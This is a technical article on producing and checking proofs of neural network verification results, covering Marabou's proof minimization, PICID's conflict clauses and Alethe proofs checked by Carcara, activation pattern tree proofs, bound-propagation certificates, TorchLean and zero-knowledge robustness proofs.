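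General-purpose checkers such as Carcara can read the Alethe proofs that PICID produces. *TorchLean* (2026) presents a system in the proof assistant Lean that uses one definition of a network both to run it and to check bounds on its outputs. This narrows the gap between the network and the query, although the fast numerical routines that run the network remain unverified. The link to Vehicle was still unfinished in May 2026, when *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) listed the use of checked solver proofs as future work. Until then, a proof in Vehicle that relies on a verifier's UNSAT answer assumes, without checking, that the answer is correct.

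## Shorter proofs and proofs in a standard format

Marabou's original method stores every lemma it learns, and the lemmas can fill the computer's memory before the search ends. This happened on 57 of 180 ACAS-Xu queries when Isac and colleagues ran Marabou with 16 gigabytes of memory. Their 2025 proof minimization method removes lemmas that aren't used to derive any contradiction. The verifier PICID also uses this analysis to shorten the search, and it writes its proofs in a format that existing checkers can read.

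### Tracing the lemmas that a contradiction needs

The signs of the coefficients in a Farkas test show which bounds the test uses. For every current bound, Marabou keeps a note of the lemma or split that produced it. When it reaches a contradiction, it works backwards:

1. It combines the rows with the leaf's vector to get the coefficients.
2. It looks up the bound that the test uses for each nonzero coefficient. If a lemma produced that bound, it marks the lemma as needed.
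3. It does the same for the vector of each marked lemma, until it reaches only bounds from the query or from splits.

Marabou numbers the lemmas in the order it learns them, so each one depends only on earlier ones, and it analyses each lemma at most once. After finishing with a node and all its descendants, it can delete the node's unmarked lemmas.

Isac and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs between 1 and 2:

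- b1 = x1 − x2, and f1 = ReLU(b1)
- b2 = −2·f1, and f2 = ReLU(b2)
- b3 = f1, and f3 = ReLU(b3)
- y = f2 + 2·f3

The property asks for y ≤ −1, which is impossible because f2 and f3 are never negative. For illustration, they assume an upper bound of 1 on b3. Marabou learns two lemmas at the root:

- **Lemma 1:** b2 = −2·f1 is at most 0, so the second neuron is inactive and f2 ≤ 0.
- **Lemma 2:** f3 = (y − f2)/2 is at most −0.5, so b3 ≤ 0.

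The vector for the contradiction multiplies f1 − b3 = 0 by −1 and f2 + 2·f3 − y = 0 by −2, which gives

−f1 + b3 − 2·f2 − 4·f3 + 2·y = 0.

The left side is at most 0 + 0 − 0 − 0 − 2 = −2. This calculation uses lemma 2 for the upper bound on b3. It does not use lemma 1, which gives an upper bound on f2, because f2 has a negative coefficient and only its lower bound is relevant. Lemma 2 doesn't depend on lemma 1 either, since it is derived only from y ≤ −1 and f2 ≥ 0. Marabou can therefore delete lemma 1.

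### Dropping lemmas that make little difference

Without lemma 2, the upper bound on b3 goes back to 1 and the maximum rises from −2 to −1, which still proves the contradiction. Lemma 2 can therefore be removed too, which leaves a single vector as the whole proof.

Isac and colleagues call this rise the lemma's contribution. It equals the absolute value of the variable's coefficient times the distance between the lemma's bound and the query's original bound. A greedy procedure drops the lemmas with the smallest contributions first, for as long as the maximum stays negative. If the maximum is −1 and three lemmas contribute 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, it drops the first two and keeps the third, and no other choice removes more lemmas from that vector.

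The procedure treats a lemma's own vector in the same way, except that the bound can be loosened only by the gap between what the vector proves and the bound required for the lemma. The published pseudocode allows the contributions to use up the whole gap. The lemma still holds in that case, but at a leaf the maximum would be 0, which is not a contradiction, so the test there has to be a strict inequality.

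Removing as many lemmas as possible from each vector does not always give the shortest proof. Suppose a vector has a maximum of −1 and depends on lemmas B and C, which contribute 0.5 and 0.6. It can do without either one but not both, and the greedy procedure drops B. If another part of the proof needs B, both lemmas stay, whereas dropping C would have saved one. Marabou therefore keeps any lemma it has already marked as needed and tries to drop the others.

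Isac and colleagues also tried a global procedure, which starts with the lemmas that depend on the most other lemmas, because dropping one of them may make a chain of others unnecessary. If dropping a lemma would raise the maximum too far, the procedure keeps it and tries the next. The procedure can remove fewer lemmas from a particular vector, since dropping one lemma with a large contribution may use up the allowed increase that would have covered several with small contributions.

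Both procedures keep the vector fixed. In the example, using a vector that multiplies the last row by −1 gives −f2 − 2·f3 + y = 0, whose left side is at most −1, so this vector needs no lemmas. Isac and colleagues leave the search for better vectors to future work.

### How much shorter the proofs become

The tests used six sets of queries: ACAS-Xu, control systems (Cersyve), a handwritten digit classifier (CORA), a wine classifier that also uses max pooling (MaxLeaky), robot navigation, and text classifiers (SafeNLP). The table gives averages for the global procedure. Proof size is the total number of vectors for leaves and lemmas.

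| Benchmark | Original size | Minimized size | Change in size | Change in checking time | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS-Xu | 302,021 | 53,145 | −82% | −88% | +8% |
| Cersyve | 163,592 | 51,493 | −69% | −80% | +20% |
| CORA | 49,202 | 11,550 | −77% | −78% | +10% |
| MaxLeaky | 55,343 | 34,847 | −37% | −29% | −1% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,027 | −69% | −66% | +7% |
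| SafeNLP | 55,067 | 10,063 | −82% | −84% | +8% |

The average ACAS-Xu proof would shrink from about 1.5 gigabytes to about 260 megabytes, with both sizes calculated as if Marabou wrote out every entry of every vector. Checking time for the ACAS-Xu proofs fell by a larger percentage than the number of vectors did. Isac and colleagues suspect that the remaining vectors contain more zeros and are therefore quicker to check.

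Tracing accounts for most of the reduction in proof size. On ACAS-Xu, it cut the average proof to 59,231 vectors by itself, and dropping small contributions removed only about 6,000 more. The greedy and global procedures gave proofs of nearly the same size everywhere except on CORA, where the greedy one reached 8,820 vectors but made verification 24 percent slower.

Tracing alone gave the shortest total time, though not the shortest proofs. Solving and checking a CORA query originally took 2,911 seconds on average, compared with 1,849 with the greedy procedure, 1,771 with the global procedure and 1,719 with tracing alone.

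These averages cover only queries that every version solved, so they leave out the ones on which the original method ran out of memory. The number of UNSAT queries solved within the limits shows the benefit there:

| Benchmark | Original | Tracing alone | Greedy | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS-Xu | 82 | 107 | 104 | 96 |
| CORA | 107 | 118 | 122 | 119 |
| MaxLeaky | 163 | 160 | 162 | 160 |
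| SafeNLP | 196 | 214 | 219 | 215 |

With tracing alone, no ACAS-Xu query ran out of memory, although 29 reached the five-hour time limit. On MaxLeaky, tracing completed a few fewer queries because the proofs shrank less and the notes about each bound also take up memory. All six benchmarks use fairly small networks. Isac and colleagues included only the competition benchmarks that Marabou could handle in reasonable time while producing proofs.

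Minimization removes lemmas but not leaves, since every leaf needs a vector. To get fewer leaves, the verifier has to search differently.

### Learning a conflict clause from a proof

A clause is a list of statements of which at least one must be true. A conflict clause records a combination of ReLU phases that the verifier has shown to be impossible. For example, "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 2 is inactive" rules out every case where both are active. Much of the speed of SAT solvers comes from such clauses, which let them skip parts of the search that would fail for a reason they have already found.

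A useful clause is built from only the splits that the contradiction depends on. A verifier could always use all the splits on the way to a leaf, but the clause would then exclude only that leaf, which is already finished. PICID finds the relevant splits by the same tracing that minimization uses. It adds the opposite phase to the clause when it reaches a bound that came from a split, and continues with the lemma's own vector when the bound came from a lemma. Dropping a lemma also drops the splits it depends on, which can make the clause shorter and therefore stronger.

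Take the toy query with inputs x1 and x2, at the leaf where both neurons are active. The vector that Isac and colleagues gave for it in 2022, (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0), relies on the row f1 = b1, which the split on the first neuron adds. PICID uses the later encoding, in which the fourth row is always f1 − b1 − a1 = 0. The vector is then (−2, 1, 0, 2, 0), which gives

−2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2·a1 − b2 = 0.

The left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 − 0 = −2. The bounds x1 ≥ 2 and x2 ≤ 1 come from the query, and a1 ≥ 0 holds in both phases. Only b2 ≥ 0 comes from a split, so the conflict clause is "neuron 2 is not active". The phase of neuron 1 does not matter, even though the search split on it first.

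PICID has now derived that the second neuron is inactive, so f2 is at most 0. The left side of the third row, f2 − y = 0, is then at most −0.25, which is a contradiction. The only bound used here that comes from a phase is f2 ≤ 0, so the new clause is "neuron 2 is not inactive". The two clauses rule out both phases of neuron 2, so the query is UNSAT. PICID does not have to check the case where the first neuron is inactive, so it needs two contradictions, while the original tree had three leaves.

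The potential gain is greater for larger networks. A clause that mentions k neurons rules out 1/2ᵏ of all phase combinations, so a clause about three of the 300 neurons in an ACAS-Xu network rules out an eighth of that network's phase combinations.

### How CaDiCaL and Marabou share the search

PICID combines Marabou with CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver. CaDiCaL handles only phases and clauses and has no access to the network's weights. Marabou handles the equations and bounds. They work together as follows:

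1. CaDiCaL asks for the next split. PICID chooses a neuron by combining Marabou's usual rule with a rule from SAT solving.
2. CaDiCaL passes each newly fixed phase to Marabou, which adds the corresponding bounds and tightens others.
3. If a tighter bound fixes the phase of another neuron, Marabou reports this to CaDiCaL. When CaDiCaL needs the reason, PICID builds a clause from the proof of the lemma that fixed the phase.
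4. If the linear constraints contradict each other, PICID sends CaDiCaL a conflict clause. CaDiCaL combines it with earlier clauses and goes back to an earlier split, sometimes undoing several at once.

The search ends with SAT if Marabou finds values that satisfy all the constraints, and with UNSAT if the clauses rule out every combination of phases. Marabou and CaDiCaL communicate through IPASIR-UP, an existing interface for SAT solvers, so another solver that supports it could replace CaDiCaL.

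### Assembling the proof in Alethe

PICID writes two files for an UNSAT answer. One contains the query's equations, bounds and ReLU constraints in SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. The other contains the proof in Alethe, a format for SMT proofs. According to *Alethe* (2021), the format grew out of a proof format from ten years earlier, used by the solver veriT, and other solvers have since adopted Alethe.

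An Alethe proof is a list of steps. Each step states a clause, names the rule that justifies it and lists the earlier steps it uses. The proof may assume only what the SMT-LIB file asserts. It must end with the empty clause, which has no statements and so cannot be true.

The steps that combine clauses use resolution, which derives "q or r" from "p or q" and "not p or r", because p is either true or false. CaDiCaL records its reasoning in LRAT, a format for SAT proofs that lists the earlier clauses that justify each new clause, so the checker doesn't have to search for them. PICID turns each LRAT step into a resolution step in Alethe.

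Like the proof tree, these steps show that no case is missing. In the toy query, the ReLU constraint gives the clause "neuron 2 is active or inactive". Resolving this with "neuron 2 is not active" leaves "neuron 2 is inactive", and resolving that with "neuron 2 is not inactive" leaves the empty clause. If PICID had skipped one of the phases, CaDiCaL would lack one of these clauses and could not finish the proof.

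### Converting the Farkas vector

The conflict clauses come from Farkas vectors. Alethe's rule for linear arithmetic, la_generic, proves that a list of constraints cannot all be true. The rule needs the Farkas proof written out in full, so PICID adds the coefficients of the bounds to Marabou's vector.

For the toy leaf with both neurons active, the list is:

| Constraint | Coefficient | Where the coefficient comes from |
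|---|---|---|
| x1 − x2 − b1 = 0 | −2 | Farkas vector |
| −b2 − 2·f1 = 0 | 1 | Farkas vector |
| f1 − b1 − a1 = 0 | 2 | Farkas vector |
| x1 − 2 ≥ 0 | 2 | −2·x1 in the combined equation |
| 1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2 | 2·x2 |
| a1 ≥ 0 | 2 | −2·a1 |
| b2 ≥ 0 | 1 | −b2 |

The weighted sum of the left sides is again −2, so the seven constraints cannot all be true. PICID leaves out the other two rows because their entries in the vector are zero.

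The resulting clause means that at least one of the seven constraints is false. Six of them are assumptions from the query, so resolution with those assumptions removes them and leaves "b2 ≥ 0 is false". The active phase of neuron 2 requires b2 ≥ 0, so the conflict clause is "neuron 2 is not active".

PICID does this conversion in exact arithmetic. If rounding in Marabou leaves a small remainder on some other variable, the list needs one more bound.

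### Lemmas without special rules

Alethe has no counterpart to the ReLU rules built into Marabou's own checker, so PICID proves each lemma from the definition of the function. In the toy query, the first row gives b1 ≥ 1, from which Marabou derives a1 ≤ 0. The Alethe proof goes through these steps:

1. An la_generic step and resolution prove b1 ≥ 1.
2. If b1 is at least 1, it cannot be at most 0.
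3. The inactive phase requires b1 ≤ 0, so neuron 1 is not inactive.
4. Neuron 1 is therefore active, and the active phase requires a1 ≤ 0.

This takes more space than naming a rule, but the checker needs no rules specific to neural networks. A mistake in a ReLU rule would cause a proof step to fail the check.

The SMT-LIB file still has to define ReLU correctly. One formulation used with PICID requires f = b if b ≥ 0, and f ≤ 0 otherwise. Together with f ≥ 0, this is exactly the ReLU function. A sample proof uses another formulation, in which exactly one phase holds. But both phases hold when b is 0, so this version excludes a value that the real network can take. The sample proof uses only the fact that at least one phase holds, which is correct. A proof that also used the claim that both phases can't hold together could miss a bad input for which some b is exactly 0, and a checker would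 accept the proof because it follows from the file. Replacing "exactly one" with "at least one" would remove this risk.

### Joining the proofs of parallel workers

PICID can also divide a query into subqueries and solve them in parallel. It puts the subqueries in a queue, and each worker takes another whenever it finishes one. As with case splits, the whole query is UNSAT only if every subquery is.

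Each subquery has its own copy of CaDiCaL and its own proof, which starts from the phases that define the subquery. The proof ends with a clause that rules out that combination of phases. Suppose PICID divides a query by the phases of neurons 1 and 2. The four proofs end with these clauses:

- Neuron 1 is not active, or neuron 2 is not active.
- Neuron 1 is not active, or neuron 2 is not inactive.
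- Neuron 1 is not inactive, or neuron 2 is not active.
- Neuron 1 is not inactive, or neuron 2 is not inactive.

After the last subquery, one worker adds the final steps. The top two clauses together show that neuron 1 is not active, and the bottom two show that it is not inactive. Combining these two results gives the empty clause. If a subquery's proof were missing, the worker could not complete these steps.

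The workers do not share the clauses they learn, so several may prove the same fact, and each copy takes up space in the file. PICID's developers plan to let workers exchange clauses along with their proofs.

### Holes

Marabou tests each Farkas vector before PICID writes it into the proof. If rounding errors have made the vector invalid, PICID still writes the clause that the vector was meant to prove, but marks it with Alethe's hole rule, which is used for steps included without justification.

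Carcara, the checker that PICID's developers use, puts such proofs in a separate category. According to SMITE, the Brazilian research group that develops it, Carcara gives one of three results: "valid" if every step passes, "invalid" if a step contains an error, and "holey" if it finds no errors but the proof has holes. Steps that use rules Carcara does not support also count as holes if the user has set Carcara to allow them.

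A holey proof does not establish UNSAT, even if it has only one hole among thousands of correct steps. For example, the version of the toy query that allows any y from 0 to 0.5 is SAT, because x1 = 2, x2 = 0 is a bad input. The proof that neuron 2 is not active is still valid for this version, because it does not use the range of y. If the file also uses a hole to conclude that neuron 2 is not inactive, the two clauses lead to the empty clause, and Carcara reports no error. Carcara would also report no error, for any query, if the file contained just a single hole that concluded the empty clause.

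To fill the hole, the user has to pass the unproved case to an outside solver, as Isac and colleagues did in 2022 when they gave failed leaves to cvc5. According to its *Proof format* documentation, cvc5 can write linear arithmetic proofs in the same format, Alethe. If cvc5 proves the clause, its steps can replace the hole, and Carcara can check the completed file. Until then, the answer depends on trusting the verifier for that case, and it should not count towards a certification rate.

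Unlike a bad vector, a hole shows the user exactly which clause still needs a proof. If a vector passed Marabou's test but failed in exact arithmetic, Carcara would report the whole proof as invalid.

### Gains and costs of a shared format

A format used by many solvers gives users a choice of checkers. Besides Carcara, the proof assistants Isabelle/HOL and Coq can rebuild Alethe proofs from SMT solvers. *Reconstruction of SMT proofs with Lambdapi* (Coltellacci, Dowek and Merz) describes work in progress on rebuilding them in Lambdapi, a proof assistant designed for exchanging proofs between systems. If one checker misses an error, another written by different people has a good chance of catching it. But proof assistants already struggle with large SMT proofs, and proofs about neural networks can be much larger, so for now PICID relies on Carcara.

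A common format would also make verifiers easier to compare. If two tools each use their own proof format and checker, a shorter proof may only mean that its checker accepts bigger steps or does more of the work itself. If both tools produce Alethe proofs, the same program can check them by the same rules.

Improvements to the checker benefit SMT users and would also benefit verifier developers. SMITE's manual describes how Carcara can fill in details that a solver left out, for example by working out which statement each resolution step removes. The solver can then write proofs quickly without these details, and a simpler checker can check the completed proof.

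The main drawback is larger files. Marabou's own format stores up to 605 numbers for an ACAS-Xu vector. An la_generic step may need those 605 coefficients, another 910 for the bounds, and the names of the constraints, all written as text. The exact coefficients are also longer, since the product of two double-precision numbers can have 106 binary digits. PICID keeps the files smaller by omitting zeros, naming each equation so that later steps can reuse it, and writing out only the lemmas that the analysis has shown to be necessary for the proof.

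Larger files take longer to check. Carcara can divide the steps of a proof among several processor threads, but it has to read the file in order first, and according to SMITE, this reading is often the bottleneck.

Nobody has proved Carcara correct. Its developers reported about 6,500 lines of Rust code for checking 90 rules, plus 2,000 lines for reading files. PICID's proofs use only a few of those rules. Carcara has also found faulty proofs from veriT, so it has had more use than a checker built for a single verifier. But a bug in the code for la_generic or resolution could still make it accept a false proof. The verified Imandra checker avoids that risk, but it reads Marabou's format and cannot yet use ReLU lemmas. A user who wants proofs with lemmas therefore has to trust an unverified checker, at least until somebody extends the Imandra proof or builds a verified checker for the part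 of Alethe that PICID uses.

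## Proofs from branch-and-bound and abstraction-based verifiers

Marabou needs little extra computation to get its Farkas vectors, because simplex has already computed them. The fastest verifiers work differently. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2025 and 2026 competitions, propagates linear bounds through the layers on a graphics processor. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), it can process tens of thousands of subproblems at once. Ladner and colleagues write that it also tunes the bounds by gradient ascent, builds the split constraints into the bound calculation and adds extra inequalities, called cutting planes, to tighten the bounds further. These methods don't produce a simplex row from which to copy a Farkas vector.

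Such a verifier can still produce evidence. The easiest way is to record the splits and have the checker solve every leaf again. Exporting the numbers behind each bound takes more work, but then the checker only has to do arithmetic.

### Recording only the splits

In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025) record only the splits. They point out that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum and Marabou all search by fixing the phases of some neurons and then bounding what remains. The only extra step needed to produce a proof is saving the list of phases that led to each closed branch. Such a list is called an activation pattern, so they call the result an activation pattern tree proof.

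Their example is a network with two inputs, four ReLU neurons and two outputs. The requirement is that y1 is greater than y2 whenever x1 is between −2 and 2 and x2 is between −1 and 1. The first bounds are too loose to settle this, so the verifier splits on neuron 4. It can close the inactive case immediately. In the active case it splits on neuron 2, where it again closes the inactive side, and then on neuron 1, where it closes both sides. The file has one entry for each of the four leaves:

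| Entry in the file | Phases | Phase combinations covered |
|---|---|---|
| `(and (< N_4 0))` | 4 inactive | 8 |
| `(and (< N_2 0) (>= N_4 0))` | 4 active, 2 inactive | 4 |
| `(and (>= N_2 0) (>= N_1 0) (>= N_4 0))` | 4, 2 and 1 active | 2 |
| `(and (>= N_2 0) (< N_1 0) (>= N_4 0))` | 4 and 2 active, 1 inactive | 2 |

The four entries cover all 16 phase combinations. The rest of the file declares the variables and states the input ranges and the negated requirement, y1 ≤ y2. The whole proof takes 27 lines. It contains no weights, because the checker reads those from the original network file. This closes one of the gaps in Marabou's proofs, whose equations come from the verifier. If a verifier dropped a minus sign while reading the network, this checker would still use the right equations, unless both programs shared the faulty code.

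### Solving each leaf again

The checker, APTPchecker, works as follows:

1. It confirms that the entries form a complete tree, in which every split has an active and an inactive side.
2. It builds a model of the network, the input range and the negated requirement.
3. For each leaf, it adds the leaf's phases to the model and asks Gurobi whether any solution exists.
4. If Gurobi finds a solution at any leaf, the checker reports the proof as uncertified. If every leaf is infeasible, it certifies the proof.

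The first step matters as much as the others. Without the second entry in the example, the other three leaves would still pass, but they would leave a quarter of the phase combinations uncovered.

A leaf usually leaves many neurons without a fixed phase. In the example's first leaf, neurons 1, 2 and 3 are all undecided. The model gives each undecided neuron a variable a, which must be 0 or 1. If the neuron's input b lies between l and u, the constraints on its output f are

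f ≥ b, f ≥ 0, f ≤ a·u and f ≤ b − l·(1 − a).

The constraints force f to be 0 and b to be at most 0 when a = 0, and force f to equal b when a = 1. Gokavarapu proves that they describe a ReLU exactly, provided that l and u are valid bounds. If the checker used u = 2 for a neuron whose input can reach 3, the model would exclude every input that makes b exceed 2, and Gurobi could report a leaf as infeasible even though it contains a bad input. The checker's bound calculation is therefore part of the trusted base.

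A smaller network shows how a leaf with an undecided neuron can pass. It comes from Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, which introduced NeuralSAT. Here x1 is between −1 and 1, x2 is between −2 and 2, and

- b1 = −0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, and f1 = ReLU(b1)
- b2 = x1 + x2 − 1, and f2 = ReLU(b2)
- y = f2 − f1 − 1

NeuralSAT has to show that no input violates the requirement y ≤ 0. Its first bound is y ≤ 1, which is too loose, so it splits on the second neuron. If that neuron is inactive, f2 is 0 and y is at most −1. If it is active, f2 equals x1 + x2 − 1. Since f1 is never less than b1, y is at most f2 − b1 − 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 3, which is at most −0.5. The proof has two leaves, and neither fixes the phase of the first neuron.

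The checker has three optimizations. The first, stabilization, finds neurons whose phase is the same over the whole input range and replaces their constraints with linear ones. It starts with rough bounds, then uses the solver to compute tighter bounds for the neurons that are still undecided. The second, pruning, starts when the checker finds an infeasible leaf. The checker tests the leaf's parent, and if that is infeasible too, it skips the leaf's sibling and moves further up the tree. The third is that the checker can process several leaves in parallel.

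On the two-neuron network, pruning would make the tree unnecessary. Once the first leaf passes, the checker tries its parent, which is the root. Since y never exceeds −0.5, Gurobi finds the root infeasible, and the checker skips the second leaf. The answer is correct, but Gurobi has solved the entire query without help from the verifier's proof.

### How many proofs passed

The evaluation used 16 ReLU networks, eight fully connected and eight convolutional, with up to 3,920 neurons and up to 1.7 million parameters. For each network, Duong and colleagues drew robustness properties at random until they had 25 UNSAT problems, which gave 400 in total. They left out ACAS-Xu because its networks have so few inputs that verifiers can solve the queries without splitting on neurons. They also left out residual networks, which the checker did not yet support.

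They compared NeuralSAT and the new checker with Marabou and Marabou's checker. A problem counted as solved only if searching, writing the proof and checking it took less than 1,000 seconds in total.

| Problems solved | Fully connected (of 200) | Convolutional (of 200) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT and APTPchecker | 186 | 177 | 363 |
| Marabou and its checker | 69 | 1 | 70 |

This comparison is fair for a user who wants a certified answer within 15 minutes. It gives little information about the two checkers, because Marabou's checker never ran on the problems that Marabou could not solve in time.

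At NeurIPS, Duong and colleagues presented a more direct comparison. They also made Marabou write activation pattern tree proofs, then ran both checkers on 54 problems that Marabou had verified. On a typical problem the checkers took about the same time, with medians of 3 seconds for APTPchecker and 4 for Marabou's checker. The means were 9 and 204 seconds, and the slowest checks took 38 and 785. (The slides label the means as medians and the other way round. But a single check of 785 seconds raises the mean over 54 problems above 14 seconds, so the labels must be swapped.)

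Surprisingly, solving the leaves again can be 20 times faster than checking the vectors already in the proof. Pruning and stabilization probably explain much of the difference, since Marabou's checker has to go through every leaf and lemma. Isac and colleagues' proof minimization cut checking time by 29 to 88 percent, so it would narrow the gap if the proofs in this comparison had not already been minimized.

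Duong and colleagues also tested how well the format works with different verifiers. They ran NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN in two configurations each, which verified between 337 and 400 of the 400 problems. The checker certified between 93.7 and 99.4 percent of the resulting proofs, which can be higher than the percentage of all 400 problems certified. They attribute the proofs the checker could not certify to leaves that were too hard for Gurobi, and do not report that the checker found any wrong answers.

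In their best configurations, NeuralSAT produced proof trees with a median of 36 leaves and 545 undecided neurons, while α,β-CROWN's had a median of 180 leaves and 179 undecided neurons. More splits make each leaf easier to check, and a checker can process separate leaves in parallel. A verifier could therefore search quickly during development and switch to a strategy with more splits for the final proof.

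Pruning alone increased the number of certified problems by 5 percent, stabilization alone by 36 percent, and the two optimizations together by 46 percent.

### Small files, but a large trusted base

An entry with 20 phases takes roughly 300 bytes in this format, so a proof with 230 such leaves would take about 70 kilobytes. By comparison, one ACAS-Xu Farkas vector takes about 5 kilobytes. The proof does not have to justify the verifier's tuned bounds or cutting planes, and developers can add new techniques to the verifier without changing the format. If a bug makes the verifier close a branch that contains a bad input, the checker should find a solution there and reject the proof.

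However, it works only for searches that split on neurons, because a search that splits only the inputs produces no tree of neuron phases to record. α,β-CROWN can also split the input range, and Kaulen and colleagues describe a 2025 addition that speeds up both kinds of search.

The larger drawback is how much the user has to trust. APTPchecker has about 800 lines of Python, compared with the 20,000 lines of α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT, but it also relies on Gurobi, a large, closed-source commercial program that uses floating-point arithmetic. The argument for the checker's correctness depends on Gurobi being correct. In that argument, each leaf is a simple linear program, but most leaves in the evaluation had hundreds of undecided neurons. Gurobi has to handle those with its own search and provides no proof of the result.

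Duong and colleagues suggest using several solvers to guard against errors. But MIPVerify passes the same kind of model to a solver, and the rounding attack of Zombori and colleagues made it return false answers with all three solvers they tried. A checker with the same weakness could certify those answers.

Duong and colleagues also did only limited testing of the checker's own code. They ran CrossHair, a tool that explores the possible paths through a program, on a version of about 100 lines that omitted the optimizations and replaced Gurobi with an invented test. CrossHair confirmed the required conditions on 58 paths before it reached its time limit. The conditions they list require the program to certify a proof exactly when every leaf passes, but do not require the leaves to cover every case.

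Exact checks could remove some of this risk. If all of a leaf's phases are fixed, Gurobi can return multipliers that show the leaf is infeasible, and a short program can check them exactly. Leaves with undecided neurons would need more splits or a proof based on relaxed constraints.

### A relaxed bound as a list of multipliers

Bound propagation already computes what such a proof needs. Gokavarapu gives an example with one neuron. The input x is between 0 and 1, b = x − 3/4 and f = ReLU(b), so b lies between −3/4 and 1/4. The verifier replaces the ReLU with a straight line that is never below it on this range:

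f ≤ (1/4)·b + 3/16.

It then substitutes x − 3/4 for b, which gives f ≤ (1/4)·x, and finally uses x ≤ 1 to get f ≤ 1/4. The same calculation can be written as a weighted sum of inequalities:

| Inequality | Multiplier | Product |
|---|---|---|
| f − (1/4)·b ≤ 3/16 | 1 | f − (1/4)·b ≤ 3/16 |
| b − x ≤ −3/4 | 1/4 | (1/4)·b − (1/4)·x ≤ −3/16 |
| x ≤ 1 | 1/4 | (1/4)·x ≤ 1/4 |
| Sum | | f ≤ 1/4 |

Each multiplier is the coefficient of a variable when the verifier replaces that variable. The coefficient is 1 for f and 1/4 for both b and x. The verifier already has these numbers in memory, so it could export them with little extra work. In his paper on incremental certificates, Gokavarapu shows that the time to check such a list grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients in the constraints and the length of the fractions.

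Only the first inequality depends on the ReLU. To check it, a program compares the line with the ReLU at both ends of the range. At b = −3/4 both are 0, and at b = 1/4 both are 1/4. The ReLU is convex, so a line at or above it at both ends cannot fall below it in between. The range of b needs a separate proof, which here follows from the range of x.

In a deeper network, each layer's lines depend on ranges that the verifier derived from earlier layers, and each range has its own multipliers. An ACAS-Xu network, with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, needs roughly 75,000 multipliers for the upper and lower bounds of all its neurons. The verifier could instead export only the slopes of the lines and let the checker repeat the substitutions, which takes more computation but still no search.

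The α and β in the verifier's name refer to quantities of this kind. An undecided ReLU also needs a lower line, and f ≥ α·b is valid for every α from 0 to 1. The verifier uses gradient ascent to find a good value, but the checker only has to confirm that α is in that range.

β is the multiplier of a split constraint. Suppose the neuron in the example is active, so that x − 3/4 ≥ 0, and the verifier needs an upper bound on −x. The input range gives only −x ≤ 0. Adding β times the split constraint gives −x ≤ −x + β·(x − 3/4) for any β that is not negative. With β = 1 the bound is −3/4, the best possible. With β = 1/2 it is −3/8, and with β = 2 it is −1/2. All three are valid. Poorly tuned or slightly rounded values therefore only loosen the bound, as long as the checker recomputes it exactly.

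### What TorchLean checks

*TorchLean*, the system built in the proof assistant Lean, comes closest to putting this into practice. Its certificates contain a range for every neuron, linear bounds for each step in the network's calculation, the α values and, optionally, the phases and their β values. Lean repeats the steps and accepts the certificate only if the results match, so an outside program can find the bounds without being trusted.

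A small test on networks for handwritten digits gives an idea of how far this has got. Each of the 30 queries asked whether a prediction was robust:

| Method | Checked in Lean | Proved robust (of 30) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | Yes | 0 | 6.05 s |
| Linear bounds (CROWN) | Yes | 6 | 22.60 s |
| CROWN with α values | Yes | 6 | 14.21 s |
| α-CROWN on an ordinary processor | No | 13 | 8.39 s |
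| α-CROWN on a graphics processor | No | 13 | 7.67 s |

The outside program proved more than twice as many predictions robust as the checked methods did. Its additional results count as verified only after Lean replays their certificates, which had not happened for the results in this table. None of these methods splits on neurons, so the test includes no proof that covers every branch of a search.

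In a second test, Lean checked robustness certificates for a digit classifier and confirmed them for 318 of 360 test images, taking 0.032 milliseconds each on average. However, that classifier is linear, so its certificates need no relaxed ReLUs.

The arithmetic is another weak point. For the 30 queries, Lean repeated the calculations with ordinary floating-point numbers. Lean cannot prove how these numbers behave, so the result depends on the assumption that rounding did not push a bound across the limit. TorchLean also has an exact model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, with theorems about its rounding, but the model is very slow. One stage of a controller-design task took about 1,212 seconds with the exact model and 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python.

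### Sigmoid, tanh and secret weights

Sigmoid and tanh have no phases, so a tree of ReLU splits cannot describe them. Bound propagation still works because it needs only a line above the curve and a line below it. Checking these lines is difficult because both functions curve upwards on one side of zero and downwards on the other, so comparing each line with the curve at the two ends of the range is not enough.

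Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, solve this by comparing the line with the curve at no more than four points. The gap between them can be smallest only at an end of the range or where the curve has the same slope as the line. An S-shaped curve has any given slope at two points at most, so it is enough to check the two ends and any points of equal slope within the range.

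One example is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), for z between −2 and 2, with two candidate lines of slope 0.2. The sigmoid has this slope at z of about −0.962 and 0.962.

| z | −2 | −0.962 | 0.962 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.119 | 0.276 | 0.724 | 0.881 |
| 0.2·z + 0.52 | 0.120 | 0.328 | 0.712 | 0.920 |
| 0.2·z + 0.54 | 0.140 | 0.348 | 0.732 | 0.940 |

The first line is above the sigmoid at both ends but below it at 0.962, so it is not a valid upper bound. The second is above the sigmoid at all four points and is therefore valid on the whole range.

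Zhong and colleagues use this test in PANDA, a system for companies that want to prove a network robust without revealing its weights. PANDA first runs CROWN, then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The search for good lines happens outside the proof, which covers only the check that the lines are valid and the arithmetic that follows. The times below are for digit classifiers with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each and 2.9 million parameters in total.

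| Activation | CROWN alone | Producing the proof | Checking the proof | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.44 s | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| Sigmoid | 0.47 s | 327 s | 14.1 s | 31 MB |
| Tanh | 0.46 s | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

Checking takes 20 to 30 times as long as running CROWN, so the method makes sense only when the weights are secret. Anyone who has the weights can recompute the bounds instead.

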